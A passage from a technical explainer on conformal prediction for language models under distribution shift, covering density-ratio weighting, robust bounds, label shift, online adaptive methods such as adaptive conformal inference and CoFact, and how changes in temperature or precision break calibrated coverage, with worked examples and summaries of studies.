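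In the example, the calibration weights add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000, and a new hard question adds 4. About 760 easy and 140 hard questions have scores at or below the old threshold. Their weights add up to 750, which is about 75% of 1,004, so the method has to raise the threshold to reach 90%. Suppose that a higher threshold includes the correct answers to 784 easy and 177 hard questions, whose weights add up to 904, just over 90% of 1,004. Coverage on the new mix is then about 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 88.5% = 90.4%. The same threshold would cover 96.1% on the original mix, so the correction enlarges the sets as much as raising the target from 90% to 96% would have before the shift.

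The weights also make the result less precise, because 200 hard questions now carry four fifths of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16), or about 308, so the 1,000 labelled questions are roughly as informative as 308 from the new mix. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets rises from about 1 percentage point to about 1.7.

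Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They ran 5,000 trials with a target coverage of 90%, and simulated a shift by picking some test cases more often than others. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio brought the average back to 90.8%. The weighted coverage varied more between trials than coverage had without the shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully accounted for this.

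### What the weights require

The guarantee holds exactly only if the developer knows the density ratio up to a constant factor. In practice, the developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled questions, for example by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration questions from an equal number of user questions. If the classifier assigns a question a probability *p* of coming from users, the question's estimated weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example, 80% of the hard questions in the combined set come from users, so a perfect classifier would assign each hard question a probability of 0.8, which gives the correct weight of 4.

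Estimated weights worked well for the airfoils, with average coverage of 91.0% for both types of classifier. But each airfoil case had only five measured features, and even then one of the classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the new data, which made that case's weight infinite. To prevent this, Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

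The calibration source must be able to produce every kind of question that users ask. If it could never produce a question about tax law, no weighting can correct for the tax questions in use. Kinds that are very rare in calibration also cause a problem. Suppose that tax questions make up 0.05% of the calibration source and 6% of use, which gives them a weight of 120. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, a new tax question accounts for 120/1,120, or 10.7%, of the total weight. The calibration scores account for the other 89.3%, which is less than the 90% required, so the set includes every possible answer. The coverage guarantee still holds, but it only supports saying that any of the answers could be correct.

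### When the answers change

Weighting also requires the relation between question and answer to stay the same. Suppose users ask the original mix of 80% easy and 20% hard questions, but the correct answers to a tenth of the questions of each type have changed since calibration. If the prediction sets miss the new answers, coverage falls from 90% to 81%. The questions are as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the weighted method returns the old threshold. Weighting would be equally ineffective if an operator had changed the model's settings.

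Label shift requires different weights. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how many times as common its correct *answer* is in use as in calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat both corrections as versions of one method, which weights each case in proportion to how much more likely it is in the new data. Suppose complaints made up 20% of customer messages in calibration but 50% after a product recall. Each complaint gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and any other message gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

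The developer can estimate the new share of complaints without labelling any new messages. If a model flags 90% of complaints and 10% of other messages, and now flags half of all messages, then half of all messages must be complaints, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This works only if complaints read as they did before. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that label shift damages both the coverage of prediction sets and the calibration of probabilities. It corrects both by reweighting, using unlabelled data from the new setting. The correction for probabilities applies to bands of scores, so it is also relevant to phrases such as "very likely".

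### Guarantees that assume only a limited shift

A developer who doesn't know what has changed may still be willing to assume the change is small. One measure of its size is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. The distance between the two mixes in the example is 0.6, because hard questions make up 20% of one and 80% of the other.

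Coverage depends only on the scores of the correct answers, which usually shift less than the questions do. A correct answer is covered when its score is at or below the threshold. If the score distributions in calibration and in use are at most ε apart, the probability of this event can fall by at most ε, so a threshold with 90% coverage in calibration still has at least 90% − ε in use. In the example, coverage fell by 15 points, so the score distributions must be at least 0.15 apart.

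Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, proved that this loss is exact, since some shift of size ε does reduce coverage by the full amount. The worst shift takes cases that scored just below the threshold and moves them above it. To guarantee 1 − α after any shift of size ε, the developer has to calibrate at

1 − α + ε

With 999 calibration questions, a target of 90% and ε = 0.05, this means taking the 950th smallest score instead of the 900th. The developer can also keep the old threshold and promise less than 90%. The table shows both options for an original target of 90%.

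| Largest shift in the scores (ε) | Calibration level needed to keep 90% | What the old threshold still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.15 | Impossible | 75% |

Once ε reaches α, no finite threshold can guarantee the target coverage. A tenth of all cases could then have scores higher than any in the calibration set, and only a set with every possible answer would be sure to cover them. The example with easy and hard questions is already past this point, because its scores have shifted by 0.15. Weighting restored coverage there with a threshold equivalent to 96%, but a developer who knows only the size of the shift can't guarantee 90% coverage with any useful set.

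Aolaritei and colleagues also allow every score to move by a small amount, which could happen if users word the same questions slightly differently. If no score moves by more than 0.03, the developer adds 0.03 to the threshold, on top of any correction for ε.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use measures of distance that count large density ratios more heavily. One of these is based on *D*, the average over the calibration distribution of (*w* − 1)², where *w* is the density ratio. If a threshold has coverage β before the shift, the lowest possible coverage afterwards is

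β − √( *D* β (1 − β) )

In the example, *D* is 0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 3² = 2.25. If the developer knows only this number, they have to allow for coverage as low as 45% at the old threshold, and must calibrate at 99.6% to guarantee 90%. This is at least possible, because a limit on *D* rules out scores that could never have occurred in calibration. But the sets would be much larger than those at 96%, because the developer doesn't know in which direction the mix has moved.

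The developer can't measure the shift in the scores without the correct answers to the new questions, and so has to guess a limit on it. Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding the parts of the calibration data with the lowest coverage and choosing a limit large enough to protect them. They reason that future data could plausibly shift as much as one part of the present data differs from the rest. In the example, this would mean setting the threshold so that hard questions alone have 90% coverage. Coverage would then be at least 90% for any mix of easy and hard questions, but the sets for easy questions would be larger than necessary. Cauchois and colleagues call this procedure heuristic. If the true shift exceeds the limit, coverage declines gradually.

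### Trusting some calibration cases more than others

The limit on the shift need not be the same for every calibration case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer give each case a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that probably resemble those in use. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

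2 × Σ *w̃ᵢ* · TV(case *i*, new case)

where *w̃ᵢ* is the weight of case *i* divided by the sum of all weights plus 1, and TV is the total variation distance.

Suppose a developer has 900 exam questions and 100 questions from a pilot with real users. The pilot questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask once the system is in use, and the exam questions are 0.2 away from it. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 36 percentage points. Giving each exam question a weight of 0.05 lowers the bound to 12 points, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 206. A weight of 0 would remove the loss, but the developer would then be relying on only 100 questions.

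These weights differ from density ratios in three ways. The developer has to fix them without looking at the data, for example by source or age. They don't require the relation between question and answer to stay the same, because the distance covers changes of any kind. If there turns out to be no shift, they don't harm the guarantee, whereas wrongly estimated density ratios can. In simple cases, the bound is looser than necessary. For example, if all calibration cases come from one distribution and only the new case differs, the loss is at most ε, half of what the formula allows.

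As Barber and colleagues acknowledge, the bound is meaningless when the distances are large, and the developer usually can't measure them. The bound supports a conditional statement, such as "These sets contain the correct answer at least 85% of the time, provided that the shift is no larger than we have assumed." The listener can't check that condition, and the developer can at best argue that it holds.

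### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

Unlike the airfoils, prompts for a language model don't come with a short list of measured features, so estimating their density ratios directly is not feasible. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DS-CP, which estimates the ratios from a numerical summary of the text. It needs labelled calibration questions and a batch of unlabelled questions from the new setting, and works as follows.

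1. An embedding model turns every question into a list of 384 numbers, such that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A classifier learns to tell the calibration questions from the new ones by these numbers.
3. The classifier's probabilities give each calibration question an estimated density ratio, which becomes its weight.
4. The method computes a weighted threshold as before, but replaces the new question's own weight with a fixed number λ, usually the largest weight of any calibration question.

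The last step deals with the problem of the tax question. With 384 numbers per question, a classifier can often tell two subjects apart almost perfectly, which gives the new questions enormous weights. Ordinary weighting would then include every answer. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the largest is 4, DS-CP replaces a new question's weight of 120 with 4. The question's share of the total falls from 10.7% to 0.4%, and the threshold stays finite. The threshold is also the same for the whole batch. Without a shift, all the weights are 1 and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

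Replacing the weight means giving up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove instead that coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ E[ *πᵢ* · TV(scores with *i* swapped, scores) ]

Here *πᵢ* is calibration question *i*'s share of the total weight, and the distance measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if that question's score were swapped with the new question's score. The loss is small if the heavily weighted questions have scores like those of the new questions, even when the texts look very different. If scores change smoothly with the embedding, close embeddings are enough to keep the loss small.

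The bound can be very conservative. Lin and colleagues simplify it, under an independence assumption, to twice the average distance between the score distributions of a weighted calibration question and a new question. In the example with easy and hard questions, these two questions are of different types 32% of the time, and the score distributions of the two types are at least 0.25 apart. The simplified bound therefore allows for a coverage loss of at least 2 × 0.32 × 0.25, or 16 percentage points, which leaves a guarantee of at most 74%. But with accurate weights, the actual coverage would be about 90%. A developer who uses DS-CP has to rely on test results to claim coverage close to 90%.

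For those tests, Lin and colleagues used a version of MMLU with 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. They did this with 16 open-weight models from families such as Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. DS-CP raised the median coverage of all 16 models and left far fewer pairs with low coverage, but its prediction sets were somewhat larger. Coverage improved most for the pairs furthest below the target and changed little for those that already met it. Lin and colleagues plot these results without listing the numbers, so the average gain is hard to state precisely.

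Lin and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method corrects the shift and does not simply enlarge every set. That reading is reasonable, but the pattern doesn't show that the method finds the right calibration questions. When two subjects look very different, a few questions get most of the weight, the effective sample size shrinks, and λ takes a larger share of the total weight. This alone makes the threshold more cautious for difficult pairs. The extra caution probably accounts for part of the gain, because coverage could again fall short for pairs with a substantial shift when λ was set below the largest weight. Raising λ to two or five times the largest weight enlarged the sets quickly and added little coverage.

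The results were similar with three embedding models, three classifiers and a second nonconformity score. Lin and colleagues nevertheless list several limits:

- A poor embedding model or classifier can weaken the correction.
- The method needs enough unlabelled questions from the new setting, so it doesn't suit a system that must answer a single unfamiliar prompt.
- A larger set after a severe shift does not mean that the model has become more reliable.
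- The tests cover only multiple-choice questions, and the main comparison is with ordinary conformal prediction.

The models are also old, and stronger ones would leave less room for coverage to differ between subjects. The median is another reason for caution about wording, because a developer faces only one shift, and coverage under that shift may still be below 90%.

### Unknown mixes of known groups

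The task is easier if the new questions come from the same groups as the calibration questions and only the proportions are unknown. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate which group a question belongs to. If λ̂ₖ is the estimated share of group *k*, and *mₖ*(*q*) of its *nₖ* calibration scores are at or below *q*, the threshold is the smallest *q* for which

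Σ λ̂ₖ · *mₖ*(*q*) / (*nₖ* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

When 20% of the questions are easy and 80% are hard, the threshold that let in 784 easy and 177 hard answers gives 0.2 × 784/801 + 0.8 × 177/201, or just over 90%. Weighting by density ratio produced the same threshold.

One version of the method estimates the shares separately for each question, and another averages the estimates over a whole batch. The batch version has a proof under a weaker condition, that the classifier's average estimate is right for every mix that might occur. This is still demanding, because a single classifier can meet the condition only if the questions' groups are almost unambiguous. Suppose a question is equally likely to be easy or hard when the two types are equally common. If hard questions then outnumber easy ones by four to one, the same question is probably hard, and a classifier that still gives an estimate of 50%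 is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on photographs from 26 groups, with 100 different mixes and a coverage target of 95%. Both maintained coverage across the mixes, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some. Setting the threshold for the hardest group also maintained coverage, but far above the target.

A third version needs no group labels, because it keeps the calibration cases most similar to the new one and weights them by similarity. Wang and colleagues offer no proof for it, and on the photographs it reached the target for most mixes but not all. They also used it to try to catch a chosen share of the false answers Llama-3-8B gave to TriviaQA and GSM8K questions. Across 100 mixes of the two datasets, the share caught stayed closer to the target than with a single threshold. TriviaQA's general knowledge questions are very easy to tell apart from GSM8K's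 school mathematics, so this test gives little evidence about groups that blend into each other, such as questions about common and rare diseases.

### What only new labels can restore

DS-CP and the methods for unknown mixes use questions from the new setting but not their answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on all such methods. The limit concerns coverage within each class, meaning among the cases that share a correct answer, such as all complaints.

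Their proof compares two possible worlds, as does the proof that no method can promise 90% on every question. Suppose that customers start to send messages in an unfamiliar style. In one world these messages are complaints, and in the other they are questions about delivery. The developer has the same labelled calibration data and the same unlabelled messages in both worlds, however many messages there are. The developer therefore can't tell which world they are in, and any method that uses no new labels treats the messages the same way in both. To cover complaints in the first world, it must usually include "complaint" in the sets for these messages. It then does the same in the second world, where this only makes the sets larger.

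The theorem is consistent with the successes of weighting because it allows for any kind of change, whereas weighting assumes that the relation between question and answer stays the same. Unlabelled questions aren't enough to confirm that assumption.

Han and colleagues also measured coverage for individual classes in image and action recognition, with a target of 90%. They compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, and set all the thresholds before the shift.

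| Shift | Overall coverage, single threshold | Worst class, single threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, single and separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted images, 100 classes | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56 and 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56 and 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88 and 13.93 |
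| One set of action recordings to another, 5 classes | 50.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.72 and 0.75 |

In the second row, overall coverage was far above the target, but the prediction sets for one class missed the correct answer four times out of five. Using a separate threshold for each class fully fixes this problem when only the class proportions change. Here the scores within each class changed too, and the benefit of separate thresholds ranged from large to none, which could not be predicted from the old thresholds.

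The developer can fix this by labelling some cases from the new setting. Han and colleagues use a binomial bound, like the one for certifying a phrase, to set a threshold for each class that is valid with 95% confidence for all classes at once. With 60 classes and a target of 90%, the thresholds are all finite only if each class has at least 74 labelled cases, or 4,440 in total. With 79 cases per class, the prediction sets were still 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds based on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

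A promise about overall coverage takes much less work to keep. The developer can draw 99 questions at random from those that users now ask, find the correct answers, and set a new threshold by the ordinary method. The rank argument then applies again, whatever caused the shift, and "about 90% of the time" is a fair description until the questions or their answers next change.

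## What can be promised when the data keep changing?

If users' questions shift every week, the developer has to label a new sample every week to restore the ordinary guarantee, and coverage is uncertain in between. Online conformal methods instead adjust the threshold after every answer. They need no assumptions about how the data change, but they guarantee coverage only on average over a long run of answers.

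### Adjusting the error level after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method on which most later ones build. For question *t*, the system builds its prediction set at an error level αₜ, which can differ from the target α. Once the system learns whether the set contained the correct answer, it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

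Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. Each hit raises it by 0.001, which makes the next set slightly smaller, so nine hits cancel out one miss. The set includes every possible answer if the level falls below 0 and is empty if the level rises above 1.

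Gibbs and Candès proved that after *T* answers

| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γ*T*)

With γ = 0.01 and a starting level α₁ of 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/*T*. The share of misses is therefore within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 answers and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

The proof is simple bookkeeping. Adding up all the updates gives

number of misses − α*T* = (α₁ − α_{*T*+1}) / γ

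The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. When it is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the next update lowers it. These bounds limit the right-hand side for any sequence of questions and answers, even one that an opponent designs to cause as many misses as possible. If the level starts at 0.1, the opponent can cause at most 12 misses in a row before the system lists every answer.

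The equation also sets a stricter limit on excess misses than on excess hits. In the example, misses can exceed the target by at most 11 but fall short of it by up to 91. The developer can therefore promise that between 909 and 1,011 of the first 10,000 sets will miss. Unlike the guarantees in earlier sections, this one involves no probability.

The proof requires that the system can always produce an output that can't be wrong. This is possible for multiple-choice questions, by including every option, and for conformal factuality, by deleting every claim. But a list of sampled answers may all be wrong however low the level falls, so the bound no longer holds.

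Gibbs and Candès tested the method on two problems where the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction, with γ = 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. They first predicted the daily volatility of share prices. In two-year windows, coverage varied no more than it would have if every day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. This was true even for Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed. They then predicted how many votes Joe Biden received in about 3,000 US counties in 2020, ordered from east to west to imitate election night. Coverage dropped sharply at changes of time zone with a fixed level, but stayed near 90% with the adaptive method.

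### What the long-run average leaves open

A user who reads "These sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time" will naturally apply the figure to the next answer, but the bound doesn't justify this. Without assumptions about the data, any option left out of a set could be correct, so only a set with every option is safe. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore describes a guarantee for a single step as impossible and aims to guarantee average coverage over time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) also treats the average as the weaker goal that remains when the developer makes no assumptions.

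A system can achieve this average without looking at the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline rule that cycles through full and empty sets in fixed proportions. This rule meets the target exactly but gives the user no information.

Adaptive conformal inference comes close to this behaviour when the step size γ is very large. With γ = 1, the bound after 1,000 answers shrinks to 0.19 percentage points. But a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.8, so each of the next eight sets contains every option. A tighter bound on the average therefore doesn't mean that the sets are more useful.

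The average is also less reassuring for someone who starts using the system in the middle of the run. A long stretch of easy questions produces many hits, which push the level far above 0.1, so the first hard questions get very small sets. With γ = 0.01, a window starting at any point can contain up to 102 more misses than the target. That would put the miss rate about 10 percentage points above the target in a window of 1,000 answers, and in a window of 100 it allows every answer to be a miss.

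In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) ran an online conformal method on a Qwen2.5 model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. The questions initially came from a mix of subjects and, in some runs, later switched to a single subject. The target miss rate was 10%.

| Questions after the switch | Misses, fixed threshold | Average set size, fixed threshold | Misses, online method | Average set size, online method |
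|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 12.6% | 8.63 | 10.1% | 8.84 |
| Computer science | 23.6% | 7.71 | 10.2% | 8.54 |
| Philosophy | 48.6% | 5.65 | 10.7% | 8.89 |

With the fixed threshold, the sets for philosophy questions shrank while the misses nearly quadrupled, so the system would have looked more certain as it became less reliable. The online method prevented this, but only by listing almost nine of the ten options. Choosing that many at random would miss about 11% of the time. The model was very weak. Its top answer was right for only 13% of questions, and a stronger model could meet the same target with much smaller sets. An operator who watched only the miss rate would also overlook the shift, because that rate stayed nearly constant.

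Long-run coverage is a poor way to compare online methods for the same reason. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, proved that their method controls the long-run error rate however it weights past prompts, even if the weights are useless. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and a dataset of prompts that can elicit toxic text, every online method they tried reached the target. Their method, which gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, had no consistent advantage over simpler ones.

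### How fast the level should change

The step size determines how quickly adaptive conformal inference recovers from a shift. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, coverage dropped from 90% to 75% when the mix changed, and a threshold calibrated at about 96% restored it. The method would therefore have to lower its level from 0.10 to about 0.04. The table shows this adjustment, assuming the miss rate changes in proportion to the level between these two points.

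| Step size γ | Answers until a 15-point shortfall shrinks to 1 point | Standard deviation of coverage afterwards | Bound on the average after 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | About 215 | 2.4 points | 18.1 points |
| 0.01 | About 107 | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 0.05 | About 20 | 8 points | 1.9 points |

A large step size corrects a shortfall quickly, but coverage keeps fluctuating because every miss changes the level a lot. Gibbs and Candès proved that coverage at a single moment is close to the target on average if the data change slowly and follow a certain kind of random process. The best step size in their bound is proportional to the square root of the speed of change. But the bound is weak, because even if the ideal level moves by only 0.0001 per answer, the bound allows a typical deviation of about 12 percentage points in the most favourable case.

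Coverage over shorter periods also depends on the nonconformity score. When Gibbs and Candès switched to a score that ignored the share price's predicted volatility that day, coverage over two-year windows swung much further from 90%, even though the long-run bound was the same for both scores.

Because a developer rarely knows the speed of change in advance, later methods adjust the step size as they go. Gibbs and Candès proposed one in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). It runs several step sizes side by side and gives more influence to those that have worked well recently. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) instead shrinks the steps over time, so that the threshold can settle if the data stop shifting. One version increases the steps again when it detects a shift.

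### Controlling errors over shorter windows

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) presents a method designed to perform well in every window of time, not just over the whole run. The method combines several copies of an online algorithm that start at different times and last for different periods, so that some always rely only on recent answers.

A loss function measures the method's performance by penalising thresholds that are too high or too low. With a 90% target, a threshold that is too low is penalised nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Over many questions, the fixed threshold with the lowest total loss is the one that covers 90% of the correct answers. The method's regret in a window is its loss minus the loss of the best fixed threshold, which can be identified only after the window ends.

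Low regret rules out the trick with full and empty sets. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1 and every correct answer scores 0.5. A rule that sets the threshold at 1 for nine questions and at 0 for the tenth has a loss of 0.05 on each of the nine and 0.45 on the tenth, an average of 0.09. A constant threshold of 0.5 has no loss, so the rule's total regret grows with every question even though its average coverage is exactly on target.

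However, regret is hard to put into words for a user. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that regret often has no direct link to the usual coverage guarantees. A developer who knows that the thresholds were nearly as good as the best fixed one can't conclude from this that "90% of this week's sets contain the correct answer".

*Beyond Reactivity* (ICML 2026) presents PACE, a method that applies a variable step size to the factuality of language models' answers. PACE makes larger updates when recent coverage is further from the target, and it also estimates how far the distribution has shifted so that it can respond before many errors accumulate. In question-answering tests, it reduced the deviation from the target error rate by up to 60% compared with other adaptive methods (for example, from 5 percentage points to 2), and coverage recovered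 more than 2.5 times as fast after abrupt shifts. PACE needs labels showing which recent answers contained errors, because it uses them to measure recent coverage.

### Where the labels would come from

This need for feedback is the main obstacle to using adaptive conformal inference in a chatbot. Forecasts of share prices and elections can be checked because the results are published anyway. But a person who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the correct answer, and rarely comes back to report it.

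User complaints are a risky substitute for checking the answers. Suppose that users report one in three misses and the system counts any answer without a complaint as correct. If the target is 10%, adaptive conformal inference will bring reported misses to 10% of answers, and the developer's records will show the target being met while actual misses are at 30%.

A developer could have experts check a random 1% of answers and update the level only after those answers. This avoids the bias, but the *T* in the bound then counts only checked answers. Getting within 0.9 percentage points of the target would take 10,000 expert judgments, spread over a million answers. Delays by the experts would also be a problem, because the basic method assumes that each label arrives before the next question. Gibbs and Candès left delayed and batched labels as an open problem.

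Labels from an automatic judge arrive faster but contain errors. In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of adaptive conformal inference that corrects for a known rate of wrong labels. With 5% of the labels wrong, 89% of the filtered medical answers contained no false claims, close to the 90% target, but the filter removed about two thirds of all claims. In practice, the developer would also have to find out how often the judge is wrong, which could change along with the questions.

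### CoFact: following the prompts without labels

CoFact needs no labels after the initial calibration. It combines conformal factuality with the weighted threshold for covariate shift, and updates the weights as each new prompt arrives. A set of models estimates the density ratio, which is how common each kind of prompt is now relative to calibration. Some models restart after every prompt, others after every two, four, eight and so on, so they draw on different lengths of recent history. CoFact averages the models, giving more influence to those that have performed well, and uses the resulting ratios to weight the calibration answers.

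The method requires stronger assumptions in return. As in other methods that weight by density ratio, the mix of prompts may change, but the chance that a given claim in a given answer is true must stay the same. The ratio must also have an upper limit and follow a specific formula that uses numerical features of the prompt and answer.

Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, Hu and colleagues state that the gap between the average error rate and the target is, with high probability, at most of the order

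max{ (*V*/*T*)^(2/3), *T*^(−1/2) } + *n*^(−1/2)

Here *n* is the number of calibration answers, *T* is the number of new answers, and *V* is the total amount the distribution changes along the way. The gap shrinks towards zero only if the changes become rarer or smaller over time. If the distribution changes at a steady pace, *V*/*T* stays constant, and so does this part of the bound.

The lemmas in the paper's appendix also lead to a weaker result, with an exponent of 1/3 instead of 2/3. If *V*/*T* is 0.001, the first term is 0.01 with the stated exponent and 0.1 with the weaker one. Both versions leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so a developer can't use them to calculate a percentage to show users. Like adaptive conformal inference, CoFact limits only the average error over the run.

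### CoFact on simulated shifts

Hu and colleagues tested CoFact on medical questions from MedLFQA and on the Wikipedia biographies that Cherian and colleagues had used, which they call WikiData. They split each dataset randomly into calibration and test halves, then drew 2,000 test prompts to simulate a shift towards medical questions with longer answers and towards biographies of people with less-viewed pages. The shift was gradual in one version and alternated regularly or at random in the other three. The table gives the range of average results across the four versions. The target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims.

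| Method | MedLFQA, answers without false claims | MedLFQA, claims kept | WikiData, answers without false claims | WikiData, claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Conditional method of Cherian and colleagues | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

CoFact came closest to the target in every version. On WikiData, a single threshold fell only about two points short, so CoFact had little to correct. The conditional method's shortfall is surprising, because Cherian and colleagues had used the method to equalise coverage between popular and obscure people, and this shift was towards obscure people. The two research teams set up the method differently, which may explain part of the shortfall.

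CoFact's good results on MedLFQA also seem to come partly from extra caution. Hu and colleagues compared it with ordinary density-ratio weighting that could use all the test prompts in advance. When the test distribution differed from calibration but stayed constant, CoFact left 90% of medical answers free of false claims, compared with 86% for the other method. Tracking changes can't explain this difference, because the test distribution didn't change. CoFact's estimated weights may have produced a stricter threshold, which would fit with its keeping 71% of claims where the other method kept 86%.

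They also ran adaptive conformal inference with the true labels. With a step size of 0.001, it left about 91% of medical answers and 90% of biographies free of false claims. With a step size of 0.01, they reported about 99% for medical answers, with only 11–16% of claims kept. These numbers don't fit the update rule, because with so few errors the level would have risen above 1 well before the end of the 2,000 answers, and the filter would then have kept every claim. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the method performs when labels are available.

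### CoFact on prompts from real users

Hu and colleagues built WildChat+ from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations to test a natural shift. They used a language model to select prompts answerable from Wikipedia, sampled 1,450 of them, and had the claims in the responses checked automatically against Wikipedia passages. The popularity of topics changed over time, so they calibrated on the earlier half of the prompts and tested on the later half.

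CoFact fell short of the 90% target for the first 50 prompts and came close to it only after about 150. The single threshold stayed below the target throughout. The conditional method kept more claims but did substantially worse on factuality. The developer could not honestly have shown "90%" beside the first answers and, without labels, could not have known when the figure became accurate.

The chosen prompts also made the test easier than ordinary use, because facts in Wikipedia tend to be stable, whereas people also ask chatbots about recent events, their own documents and matters of opinion. Even for these prompts, the labels could be debatable. For example, CoFact removed the claim that Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, is "open-source", and Hu and colleagues count this as a successful correction. Microsoft publishes most of the underlying code under an open licence but distributes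 the finished program under a different one.

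## What happened when language models were tested outside their calibration conditions?

Weighted and online methods adjust the threshold when the data shift, but only if the developer has implemented them. A developer who overlooks a change keeps the old threshold and still tells users "90%". Several studies from 2026 measured how far off that figure can be by keeping the threshold fixed while changing the model's settings, the model that wrote the claims or the kind of document.

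### A change of temperature or precision

Doula and Mühlhäuser studied inference-time model shift, a change in a model's settings after calibration. They tested eight small language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, at three levels of numerical precision (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. For each of the 12 combinations, they calibrated a threshold with a 90% target. They then applied all 12 thresholds to a model running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

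On MMLU-Pro, the threshold calibrated at those same settings gave 90.2% coverage, averaged across the eight models. The other 11 thresholds gave 63.9% on average. The worst of the 11 for each model gave 50.8%, so a system with a stated coverage of 90% would have missed the correct answer to about half the questions.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives three answers the raw scores, or logits, 2, 1 and 0. The usual formula divides each logit *z* by the temperature *T* before turning it into a probability:

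probability of answer *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / ( e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + e^(*z*₃/*T*) )

The nonconformity score is 1 minus this probability.

| Temperature | Score of first answer | Score of second answer | Score of third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.883 | 0.984 |

With a threshold of 0.80 calibrated at temperature 1, the prediction set contains the first two answers. At temperature 0.5, the second answer's score rises to 0.883, which is above the threshold, so the set excludes that answer. The model still ranks the answers in the same order, and its top answer is right as often as before, but the set now misses the correct answer whenever it is the second one.

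The same change can also raise coverage, because a lower temperature reduces the score of the top answer. This matters when a model's top answer is nearly always right, as Qwen2.5-7B's is on DBPedia-14, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. With matching settings, its sets had 90.8% coverage and contained 0.92 answers on average, so some were empty. With thresholds from other settings, average coverage rose to 94.6%, apparently because fewer sets were empty.

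The next table shows each benchmark's results averaged over the eight models. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and in MobileActions the model must match a request to a function on a phone.

| Benchmark | Coverage, same settings | Coverage, other settings (average) | Coverage, other settings (worst) | Set size, same settings | Set size, other settings (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
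| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
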